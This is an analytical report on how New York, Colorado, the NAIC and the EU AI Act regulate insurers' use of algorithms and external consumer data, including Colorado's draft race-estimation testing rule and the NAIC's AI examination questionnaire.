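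The department relaxed its position on proxies after its January 2024 proposal, which would have made insurers demonstrate that external data did not serve as a proxy for a protected group. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) explains that in the final version the department only asks insurers to evaluate how far the data correlate with group membership and, where they do, to consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires their use. Read literally, that would cover almost all data, since most facts about a person correlate a little with race or sex. Debevoise reads it as aimed at data that predict claims largely because of their link with a protected group, which is close to the definition that Prince and Schwarcz use.

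The notice of an adverse decision should now name the source of the information, state whether the insurer uses AI and external data, and explain how to request the specific data behind the decision. If an insurer turns an applicant away in an accelerated process, it has 15 days to tell her why. If external data were the reason, the insurer must also give her a way to check the data for errors.

Insurers had asked how they could test for effects on groups they don't record. New York has discouraged them from asking about race since a 1964 circular letter. The department answered that they need not collect new data, but should test for any characteristic they can determine from data they hold or reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. In practice that means race and perhaps sex, because nobody has a good way to infer disability or religion from an application form.

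### Colorado's definition of unfair discrimination

Colorado chose a statute. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly on the basis of race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. Its definition of unfair discrimination includes any case that has these four elements:

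- the insurer uses external consumer data, or an algorithm or predictive model that draws on them
- the data or model correlate with one of the listed characteristics
- their use leads to a "disproportionately negative outcome" for the group
- that outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs

Colorado's definition compares groups, rather than two people of equal risk as the traditional standard does. An insurer can therefore breach it even if it charges identical applicants the same price, and nobody has to prove intent. In comments to the state's regulators, the American Academy of Actuaries, the profession's public policy body, called this a "fundamentally different standard" and asked how anyone would measure a disproportionately negative outcome.

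The last element is the hardest to apply. The hypothetical insurer with 1,000 customers prices by occupation alone, and group B pays 40.80 more than group A on average. On one reading, this is lawful because group B's claims also cost 92 more on average, so the gap is well within what losses justify. On another reading, only the effect of occupation itself counts, which would justify a gap of 12, less than a third of the actual one. The first reading lets the insurer justify the gap by the difference in claims between the groups, even though it is forbidden to price by group. The legislature can hardly have wanted that, but the wording permits it.

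The Act also protects much of ordinary underwriting. A life insurer may still use medical, family, occupational and behavioural information that has a direct, actuarially sound relationship to mortality. The insurer need not test this information unless it is used in a model that also uses external data. A separate clause leaves the existing state provision on pricing by sex unchanged. The ban on discriminatory external data applies "pursuant to rules" that the insurance commissioner adopts for each type of insurance, so its effect depends largely on those rules.

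### Regulation 10-1-1: governance without a test

The Colorado Division of Insurance adopted its first rule for life insurers, Regulation 10-1-1, in September 2023. The rule covers only racial discrimination, although the Act lists many other characteristics. An insurer that uses external data must set up a framework to check whether the data lead to unfair discrimination. The board or one of its committees oversees the framework, senior managers are accountable for it, and a group from departments such as legal, underwriting, actuarial and data science runs it.

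Much of the work is record-keeping. The Colorado Division of Insurance's current *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements* calls for an up-to-date inventory of every external data source, algorithm and model, with version numbers, purposes and outputs, and an explanation of each material change. If a vendor replaces version 3 of a mortality score with version 4, the insurer has to record the change and the reason for it. The insurer remains responsible when it uses a vendor's model, and it must document how it chooses vendors. It must also monitor each model for performance drift and describe the quantitative tests it has run under the Division's requirements.

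In Colorado, an insurer's complaints procedure must give applicants "information necessary to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision based on external data. This requirement is vaguer than New York's list, though a separate Colorado law, SB 26-189, now covers notices about automated decisions.

Every December, life insurers that use external data must file a report of no more than ten pages in which an officer attests that the company complies. If the officer can't, the company must file a plan for correcting the problem. Insurers that use no external data must instead attest to that each year.

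In August 2025 the Division extended the regulation to car insurance and health benefit plans, effective 15 October. The health plans filed progress reports that December, and their first full reports were due on 1 July 2026. Federal law already allows only a few specified factors to affect the price of a comprehensive plan, so for these insurers the rule matters mainly in marketing, claims and the approval of treatment. Medical records don't count as external data for them. If an insurer uses external data or a model in deciding to deny or change a treatment request, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision. The amended rule also requires external data to be credible, relevant and appropriate for their purpose (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*).

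### Estimating race from a name and an address

The governance rule left testing to a second regulation. The Division released a draft on 27 September 2023, a week after it adopted the first, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023). The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, applies only to life insurers that use external data in underwriting. External data includes credit, purchases, social media, home ownership, education and court records, but not application answers, MIB data, prescription histories or driving records. An insurer whose accelerated programme relied only on the excluded sources would not have to run the test.

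An insurer covered by the draft starts by estimating the race or ethnicity of everyone who has applied since it began using such data. The Act says that nothing in it requires insurers to ask applicants their race, so the draft prescribes a statistical method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). Researchers first combined surnames with addresses to study racial gaps in health care, and first names came later. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For a person with surname s, first name f and address g, the probability of belonging to group r is

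P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) ÷ (the same product added up over all groups)

P(r | s), which comes from census tables, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(f | r) is the share of the group that has that first name, and P(g | r) is the share of the group that lives in that area.

An example in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) uses only the surname and address. A person called Diaz in the Californian ZIP code 90403 has an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13.4% probability of being white. Now add a first name that, in invented figures, 4 in 1,000 white people have and 1 in 1,000 people in every other group. The white probability is multiplied by four relative to the rest:

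Hispanic: 0.81 × 1 = 0.810

white: 0.134 × 4 = 0.536

all others: 0.056 × 1 = 0.056

Dividing each by the total of 1.402 gives 58% for Hispanic and 38% for white. The insurer could then label this person Hispanic or count them as 0.58 of a Hispanic applicant and 0.38 of a white one.

The formula assumes that within a racial group, names and addresses are unrelated. That is often false, since relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other.

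### The tests on approvals and premiums

With everyone sorted into Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander (API), and white, the insurer runs a logistic regression on its decisions. This is a formula that estimates how each factor changes the odds of approval:

log-odds of approval = constant + controls + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × API

Each group variable is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, so b₂ measures how Black applicants fare relative to white ones. The draft allows controls only for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use, not for health history.

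The insurer then checks whether each gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If it isn't, testing stops. If it is, the insurer converts the result into percentage points, and testing also stops if the gap is below 5 points. For example, if approval rates after the controls are 90% for white applicants and 86% for Black applicants, the insurer tests no further, even if a single credit variable accounts for the whole gap.

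The premium test works similarly. A linear regression with the same controls compares the price per $1,000 of cover, and the insurer goes on to the next stage if a group's price is significantly different from the white price and at least 5% above the average for all policies. On a $500,000 policy that costs $1,000 a year on average, 5% is $50. Because the 5% is measured against all customers rather than white customers, the test is more lenient when the group is large. If half an insurer's customers are Black and pay $2.10 per $1,000 while the others pay $1.90, the average is $2.00, so the Black customers' price is exactly 5% above average even though it is over 10% higher than what the others pay.

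### What follows a failure

An insurer over either threshold must find the variables responsible. It fits two regressions that include every variable it uses, traditional and external, and adds estimated race to the second. It then compares the coefficient, or weight, of each external variable across the two regressions. Under the draft, any difference makes the variable, and any model that uses it, unfairly discriminatory. The insurer must immediately take reasonable steps to remedy this and test again to show that the steps worked.

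The draft makes a legal rule of the proxy test that the Federal Trade Commission applied to credit scores in 2007. In the example with 1,000 customers, adding group as a variable cuts the weight for manual work from 68 to 20, so occupation would fail if it counted as external data. The draft therefore resolves the Act's ambiguity in favour of the stricter reading, under which a variable's weight must not depend on its correlation with race.

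But the draft has no tolerance for small changes in a variable's weight, so nearly every variable would fail. A weight that went from 20 to 19.9 would fail, as would one that went from 68 to 20. In its comments on the draft, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) pointed out that adding a variable to a regression often changes the existing coefficients, because the software estimates them jointly. In a logistic regression, adding race will usually change even the coefficient of a variable that has no correlation with race, as long as race helps to predict the outcome. Unlike New York's letter, the draft also gives the insurer no chance to defend a variable as necessary.

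The missing health controls make this worse. If one group has more untreated diabetes and the insurer refuses more of that group's applicants for that reason, the first regression will show a gap that has nothing to do with external data. The second stage could still clear such insurers, but as written it would probably fail most of them over a trivial change in a coefficient. The Academy asked why the Division had left health history out.

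Small insurers have the opposite problem. Suppose a company approves 540 of 600 white applicants and 24 of 30 Black applicants. The gap is 10 points, twice the threshold. But a gap that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the company passes the test without examining any variables.

### How labelling errors change the result

Xin and colleagues checked the estimates against the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, who state their own race when they register. The method gave each voter the most probable label and was right for 81% of them. The errors were unevenly spread, as percentages calculated from the paper's counts show:

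| Group | Members labelled correctly | People with this label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |

Almost a third of Black voters in North Carolina were labelled white. An insurer that compares results by label is therefore comparing mixed groups. Suppose it refuses 17% of Black applicants and 10% of everyone else, and its labelling errors match North Carolina's. Applicants labelled Black are 74% Black, so their refusal rate is about 15.2%. Those labelled white are 11% Black, so theirs is about 10.7%. The true gap of 7 points is measured as 4.4, which is below the draft's threshold of 5, so the insurer passes. The true gap would have to be nearly 8 points to reach the threshold.

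That calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, but the same study shows that they can be related. The researchers matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Blending alone should have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with estimated race it was $3.42. After adjustment for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still about 30% too large.

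The likely cause is that the method relies on neighbourhood. It tends to label people in mostly white areas as white whatever their race, so the labels partly sort people by address, and car premiums depend heavily on address. Life insurance prices usually don't, so I doubt the inflation would be as strong there.

A life insurer that used court records or home ownership could still see some of it. Without knowing people's real race, an insurer can't tell whether its test is too lenient or too harsh. Xin and colleagues conclude that such results should be used as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on race and run the comparison without showing the insurer that data.

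### Why Colorado has no testing rule

The Division held a hearing on the draft in October 2023 and took written comments that month. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's trade association, presented its own draft, which let insurers choose among methods of inferring race and began with a screening test of the model's output. In July the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the flexibility but doubted that an insurer would have enough life insurance applications from Colorado for a significant result after dividing them by product and type of underwriting. After a meeting with the Division and the ACLI in September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with participants who had called premiums a poor outcome to test, because premiums depend on many things besides the model. It asked the ACLI for a revised version.

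The Division has instead put off the reporting duty three times. In October 2024, Bulletin B-10.004 excused life insurers from describing any quantitative testing in that year's report, because no rule yet specified what to test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to the 2025 reports but required a description in later ones. The Division dropped that deadline on 10 June 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now lasts until the Division adopts testing rules, and it also covers car and health insurers. The Division does not appear to have adopted any such rules since.

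The Division says it granted the waivers because it has not adopted a rule, but it doesn't seem to have explained why it hasn't. The technical objections probably account for part of the delay, but most of the problems they raise look fixable. The Division could set a tolerance for changes in coefficients, add health history to the controls, and let small companies pool several years of applications. The objections justify revising the draft, but three years later there is no second draft.

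Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to remedy unfair discrimination that they detect through the Division's testing requirements, but no such requirements exist. The Act's general ban still applies, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's models, but insurers have no agreed way to show that they comply.

Insurers objected to Colorado's approach before the state had drafted its testing rule. Morelli, in *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, quotes Brian Bayerle, an ACLI actuary, who said the governance rule proposed in early 2023 was "extremely prescriptive" and seemed unworkable. Consumer groups had backed the principle of testing in 2021, two years before they could see the regression tests. The Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Consumer Letter in Support for SB21-169* (2021) described testing as a "reasonable ask". The Consumer Federation of America,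 in *Important Insurance Anti-Discrimination Bill Becomes Law*, welcomed the duty to show that external data and algorithms do not discriminate.

Test results from actual life insurers are hard to find, partly because the Act treats whatever insurers give the Division under it as trade secrets. These documents are exempt from open-records requests and subpoenas, and a refused applicant can't use them as evidence in a lawsuit. The commissioner may, however, publish aggregated or anonymised figures.

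## State rules across the United States, 2023 to 2026

New York and Colorado wrote new rules for insurers that use external consumer data. Most other states have said that their existing insurance laws apply to software, and have focused on whether insurers keep it under control.

### The NAIC's model bulletin

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state's regulator can issue under its own authority. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

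Under the bulletin, every insurer licensed in the state should have a written programme for any AI system that makes or supports a regulated decision, from marketing to claims. Senior managers run the programme and answer for it to the board or a committee. It should include an inventory of models, procedures for checking data, and tests for errors, bias and drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change). Controls should be stricter where a mistake could harm consumers more. The insurer also needs procedures for telling consumers that it uses AI and giving them an "appropriate" level of information, a term the bulletin does not define.

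The insurer remains responsible for software it buys. Where possible, it should negotiate contracts that let it audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023) identified this as a sticking point in the draft, since vendors would have to accept inspection by 50 state departments. The final version calls only for terms that are "appropriate and available", and a small insurer may not be able to get them from a large vendor.

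An examiner may ask for the written programme, the inventory, and records of testing and validation. For software bought from a vendor, the examiner may also ask for the contract, any audit results, and records of the insurer's checks on the vendor.

The bulletin explains how a regulator reads existing laws, mainly those on unfair trade practices, and creates no new offence. An insurer may show that it complies by means the bulletin doesn't describe. A regulator therefore can't normally punish an insurer just for having no written programme. But if the regulator suspects unfair discrimination, an insurer with no records will find it hard to defend its decisions.

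The bulletin also does not widen the meaning of unfair discrimination. It defines an "adverse consumer outcome" as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that breaks the insurance laws the regulator enforces. In a state that only forbids treating equal risks differently, refusals based on a score may not count as adverse consumer outcomes, even if the insurer refuses twice as many Black applicants as white ones.

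### A common questionnaire for examiners

The bulletin left each examiner to decide what to ask. In 2025 the NAIC's working group on AI published a draft questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which it has since renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Regulators can attach it to an examination of an insurer's finances or treatment of customers. Version 5.0, which the NAIC (2026) presented at the end of August, has four optional exhibits.

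In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in each part of the business. A life insurer might report four systems in underwriting, one of them installed in the past year. The insurer then counts the models with a direct consumer impact, meaning they automate or assist decisions about consumers, and those with a material financial impact. Each count separates generalised linear models (GLMs), generative AI or agentic AI (software that carries out a series of steps by itself), and everything else. The examiner can also request the full inventory, with the risk level the insurer has given each model.

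Exhibit B covers the written programme, and the insurer completes it as a narrative or a checklist. In the narrative, the insurer explains who maintains the programme, what is reported to the board and how often, and whether the people who test a model are independent of those who built it. It must also describe how it ensures that models that make or recommend decisions can be explained. One question is whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced a system, which could matter if those staff caught the system's mistakes.

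Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk models, and Exhibit D covers the data that go into models. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, regulators want to know about training data, validation and changes over time, and whether a company can audit and explain a result.

An examiner can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer seems to make little or low-risk use of AI, so the extent of the review depends heavily on how the insurer classifies its own models. The regulator may set the threshold for what counts as material or accept the insurer's. The supplement calls for "inherent" risk ratings, which ignore any controls, so an insurer can't rate a mortality score as low-risk on the grounds that an underwriter reviews its refusals. The insurer could still underestimate how much the score matters, and the examiner might then never reach Exhibit C.

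The working group removed the definition of GLMs from an earlier draft, and one participant asked why, according to the minutes of a February meeting published by the NAIC (2026). But Version 5.0 classifies GLMs as machine learning and states that they too can cause unfair discrimination. Including them is the right choice, because a GLM can discriminate by proxy just as a more complicated model can. Its simple formula makes the surcharge easier to find, but someone still has to check for it. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported in September that the NAIC was broadening its trial of the questionnaire.

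### The twelve-state pilot

Twelve states began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Each chose which companies to include, mainly insurers based in the state. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), some states added the questions to examinations or financial analyses, while others made a more general inquiry. In Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, lawyers advised insurers that their answers, even to an informal inquiry, might influence the scope of a later examination.

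The published findings so far concern the questionnaire, not the insurers' models. Regulators reported in June that they needed to tighten the definitions and the wording on materiality, and to separate an "AI program" from a "governance program" (NAIC, 2026). Without tighter definitions, an insurer that counts every generalized linear model will look far more automated than one that counts only its language models. The states promised companies confidentiality under their examination powers, so insurers' answers are unlikely to become public.

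Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (December 2025) that trade groups had heavily criticised the project before it began. One edit proposed in comments to the NAIC on version 2.0 would have narrowed the tool's focus from consumer risk to "direct" consumer risk. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Exposure Draft of AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025) was more favourable, welcoming a consistent set of questions as useful to both regulators and insurers.

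Several changes since then should please insurers. They can submit an existing inventory in place of Exhibit A, and refer a regulator to answers they have already given another state. Exhibit B now includes a statement that its questions create no new requirements. The draft marked up by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, also listed product review and form filing as occasions for using the tool, but Version 5.0 omits both. Those reviews can take place before a product reaches customers, whereas an examination usually covers what a company has already done.

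The working group planned two more rounds of public comment and a vote at the NAIC's autumn meeting. That meeting was under way on 15 November, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Washington state Insurance Commissioner Kuderer elected chair* (2026), but the NAIC does not appear to have announced adopting the supplement. The working group's chair, Nathan Houdek, left office as Wisconsin's insurance commissioner on 4 December, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026).

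California is also surveying insurers about their AI systems, controls and vendors, with answers due by 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The state will use the answers and a public workshop on 15 December to decide whether it needs further safeguards or disclosure standards.

### A register of vendors

An insurer can give an examiner only the information its vendor has provided. If forty insurers buy the same mortality score, regulators may ask all of them the same questions when none of them knows how the score works.

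A second NAIC working group has proposed that data and model vendors register with regulators, who could then question them directly. Silverstein (2026) reports in *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* that the group was still discussing revisions in March.

Regulators would learn from registration which companies supply the market and whom to contact. Registration would not be approval of a score, and regulators would have to be careful that vendors didn't advertise it as approval. A vendor also can't answer every question, because the same score can have very different effects at an insurer that refuses applicants who score below 30 and at one that only sends them for a blood test.

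### Colorado's new law on automated decisions

Colorado passed a general AI Act in 2024, covering fields including lending, employment, housing and insurance. It would have required companies to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The governor signed it with reservations, and the legislature postponed it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

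The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, including by scoring or ranking people. It applies even when a human makes the final decision, which makes it much broader than the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review.

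Before using such software, a company must tell people that the software will play a part in the decision. A prominent public notice, or a link near the place where the customer applies, is enough.

If the result is an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
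- an explanation of her rights to correction and human review

The list does not include the reason for the decision. A lender could tell a rejected borrower that software scored her application, that the score led to the refusal, and that she can ask which kinds of data it used. She might then learn that the data included her bank records, but not that one missed payment made the difference. The lender can also withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The 2026 Act drops the 2024 Act's requirement to give the reason, though other laws, including federal lending rules, may entitle her to it.

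The applicant can ask for instructions on obtaining and correcting inaccurate personal data, though not a score or prediction. She can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the software. The reviewer must also have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law does not require anyone to tell the applicant what those factors were.

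A higher price counts as an adverse outcome only if it is materially worse than what similar customers pay and is reasonably likely to limit or otherwise fundamentally alter the person's access to the service. A life insurance applicant who merely missed the preferred class would probably get no notice even if the law applied to her insurer.

### How the Colorado law treats insurers

The law lists insurance, including underwriting and pricing, among the fields it covers. But under section 6-1-1708, an insurer or affiliate subject to section 10-3-1104.9 is "in compliance" with the whole law in the practice of insurance. Section 10-3-1104.9 codifies SB 21-169, Colorado's 2021 Act on external consumer data. The exemption therefore covers most life insurers, which don't have to send the 30-day notice or offer the human review.

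The new law's exemption depends on whether the 2021 Act covers the company, not on whether it covers the model. Suppose a life insurer uses a machine-learned score to refuse applicants, and the score is built only on prescription histories, which Colorado's draft testing rule left out of its definition of external data. The company is subject to the 2021 Act because it is an insurer, so it appears to be exempt from the new law, yet the 2021 Act's rules on external data may not apply to this score. A court could read "subject to" more narrowly and consider whether the 2021 Act's duties apply to the particular decision, though the wording favours the insurer.

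An insurer outside the exemption must at least send the notice after an adverse outcome. This is the only duty specified in the law for such insurers, and it is unclear whether the duties on prior notice, correction and human review also apply.

The law also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from its main duties. This includes health insurers, because HIPAA covers health plans, including Medigap. Exempt organisations only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

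To make up for the exemption, the law adds a sentence to section 10-3-1104.9 that allows the insurance commissioner to adopt or update rules on insurers' notices and disclosures to consumers. That power took effect in May 2026, and the commissioner has no deadline for using it. The attorney general, however, must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the content of notices after adverse outcomes and on correction and human review. Those rules can include guidance for particular industries, but an exempt insurer doesn't have to follow them.

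For now, a Coloradan refused a loan with the help of software will have clearer rights under the new law than one refused life insurance in the same way. The insurance applicant gets a federal notice if a consumer report contributed to the refusal, and whatever information the insurer provides under Regulation 10-1-1 if external data contributed.

The law may affect vendors more than life insurers. An unaffiliated company that sells an insurer a mortality score has no exemption of its own. It must describe the score's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and tell the insurer about material updates. These disclosures provide much of what an insurer needs for the NAIC's questionnaire, and a small insurer might not have been able to obtain them through negotiation.

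Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a company normally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The law gives applicants no new right to sue.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might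 force AI models to produce false results.

That complaint does not apply well to insurance pricing. An insurer that charges discrimination-free prices can still accurately record what office workers cost on average. The law would change what the insurer may charge them, as the ban on race-based premiums did.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force needs a federal statute or constitutional provision that overrides the state's rule. In insurance, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 weakens the task force's two most obvious arguments. Congress consented to state regulation of insurance in that Act, and the Supreme Court has read that consent broadly, which makes it harder to argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Act also makes it harder to argue that existing federal law already overrides them. The order directed the FTC to explain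 when its power over deceptive practices displaces state AI laws, but under the Act the FTC's general powers apply to insurance only where state law does not regulate it.

The protection has limits:

- It does not cover other constitutional claims. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled on equal protection grounds against an Alabama tax that favoured local insurers, despite the 1945 Act. The Justice Department could try a similar argument against a rule that makes insurers adjust their models by race.
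- It covers only laws that regulate the business of insurance. SB 21-169 and the unfair-trade laws behind the NAIC bulletin clearly qualify. Most of SB 26-189 is general consumer law and doesn't. A vendor register falls somewhere between, because in a 1979 antitrust case the Supreme Court held that an insurer's contracts with pharmacies were not the business of insurance.
- It does not stop Washington from attaching conditions to grants.

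Under the 1945 Act, a federal statute can override state insurance law only if it specifically relates to insurance, so a general ban on state AI laws that never mentioned insurance would probably leave state insurance rules in force. Adding a few words to extend the ban to insurance could allow it to override all of them.

State insurance regulators have continued their work despite the order. The twelve-state pilot started three months after the order, and the participants included Florida, Iowa and Louisiana, which all have Republican governors.

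### Inspecting documents, testing outcomes and informing applicants

The NAIC's questionnaire, Colorado's draft regulation and SB 26-189 are each good at finding different faults. The questionnaire relies on an insurer's documents, the draft regulation relies on a test of the insurer's decisions, and SB 26-189 relies on notices to the people affected.

| Fault | Insurer's documents | Test of outcomes | Notice to the applicant |
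|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy confused two customers | Rarely show it | Misses it if errors fall evenly across groups | Best chance, if it gives the reason |
| Occupation acts as a proxy for race | Show that the model uses occupation, but not the effect | Can measure the effect, given data on race | Can't show it |
| A vendor changed its score and nobody retested it | Show a gap in the records | Finds it only if gaps between groups change | Can't show it, though a version number may help |
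| Underwriters approve every refusal the software suggests | Show it if the insurer records overrides | Misses it if no group does worse | May mention a human review that meant little |

Documentation lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. It also covers faults unrelated to protected groups, such as a failure to test a model since 2023. But a well-documented model can still discriminate. The insurer in the example with 1,000 customers could produce a validation report showing that occupation predicts claims, an inventory showing that its model doesn't use group membership, and the signatures of everyone who approved it. These documents would all be accurate, but group B would still pay a surcharge because the model uses occupation.

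Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit-rating agency for insurers, told the NAIC's working group in August that two companies can have the same policy but very different governance in practice. He suggested looking for an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. A monitoring report that never leads to change is weak evidence of good governance. When he asks insurers about governance, they most often say that a human is involved. They mostly answer in conversation, with little documentation.

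He also warned that a system's behaviour can change even if the model stays the same, for example when a company gives the system better tools or wider permissions. An inventory of model versions would not show this change, but a test of outcomes might detect it because it measures the decisions regardless of what produced them.

A discrimination test detects only the differences it is designed to measure. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each of two groups, and mixed-up pharmacy records lead it to refuse 25 healthy people in each group. These errors create no difference in refusal rates between the groups, so a test that compares those rates would miss them. Each of the 50 people could probably spot the error if the insurer told them which prescription led to the refusal.

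Notices work only for people who receive them and follow them up, and a person who gives up on buying insurance never appears in the complaint figures. Notices can also help a regulator decide which model to test, for example if 28 of 30 people who complain about refusals name the same version of the same vendor's score. SB 26-189 makes the vendor and version available on request, but not from the insurers it exempts.

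The three methods therefore work best together, because the inventory shows what there is to test and the complaints show where to start. Most states that follow the NAIC have adopted only part of this combination. The bulletin encourages insurers to test for unfair discrimination but does not specify a test or threshold, so an examiner who asks for the results will see the measures the insurer chose.

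## The EU AI Act: which insurance models it covers and what it requires

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to AI in every industry and classifies systems by their use. It bans a few uses and imposes few or no duties on most others. Its strict requirements apply to high-risk systems, where a bad decision could seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act puts duties on the company that builds a model as well as on the insurer that uses it, whereas American insurance rules mostly put them on the insurer. EU product law similarly puts duties on the makers of lifts and medical devices.

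Insurers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements for their models until 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, so an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed it. The delay doesn't apply to the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot, as Clancy (2026) noted in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

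### What point 5(c) covers

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 5(c) covers AI systems meant for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in the case of ...". The Act doesn't define these terms. The fullest guide to them is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which discusses insurance in paragraphs 310 to 328. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

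The Commission reads the point as covering a system that does either risk assessment or pricing, even though the text joins the two with "and". Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or to set terms such as exclusions and deductibles. A model that only sorts applicants into "accept" and "refuse" is therefore high-risk, even if an ordinary rate table then sets the price.

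The Commission gives two examples of systems in the category. One reviews life insurance applications and estimates each applicant's probability of death from age, health, family history, habits and occupation. The other assesses no one individually, but sets the premium for everyone in a risk group by predicting the group's yearly medical cost and adding expenses and a profit margin. If it predicts €2,000 per member and adds €400, every member pays €2,400.

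The Commission doesn't count product design as a covered use, such as using AI to find groups of customers that lack suitable insurance and simulate prices for them, as long as the insurer doesn't use the system to assess or price individual cases. The distinction is narrow, because a design tool can determine most of a price before anyone applies.

The Act's strictest rules also don't currently cover claims handling, one of the main uses of AI in American health insurance. In its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe asks why, since a refused health claim can hurt a patient as much as an exclusion in the policy. This is probably because point 5(c) mentions only risk assessment and pricing, and guidelines can't add to it. The association suggests that the Commission consider adding claims systems to Annex III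 itself.

The Commission includes long-term care insurance, accident and sickness cover, private policies that top up a public health system, and credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. It excludes car and home insurance, and insurance-based investment products, whose value depends on financial markets. The actuaries warn that this makes the classification depend on the product's label, so the same model applied to the same risk could be classed as high-risk in one policy and not in another.

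Personal pensions have caused the sharpest argument about which products the Act covers. Paragraph 317 of the draft includes them insofar as they can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, replied that point 5(c) does not mention pensions and that the Commission can't add them through guidance. The objection looks sound, because the draft itself describes the Annex III list as exhaustive and open to change only by a delegated act, a formal amendment the Commission makes under powers in the Act. A lifetime annuity from an insurer may count as life insurance anyway, so paragraph 317 matters most for other kinds of pension.

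### Human review and the exemptions

Human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within point 5(c), which is the largest difference from Article 22 of the GDPR. If an underwriter reads every file and makes her own decision, Article 22 does not apply, but the AI Act still covers the system that produces the score she sees.

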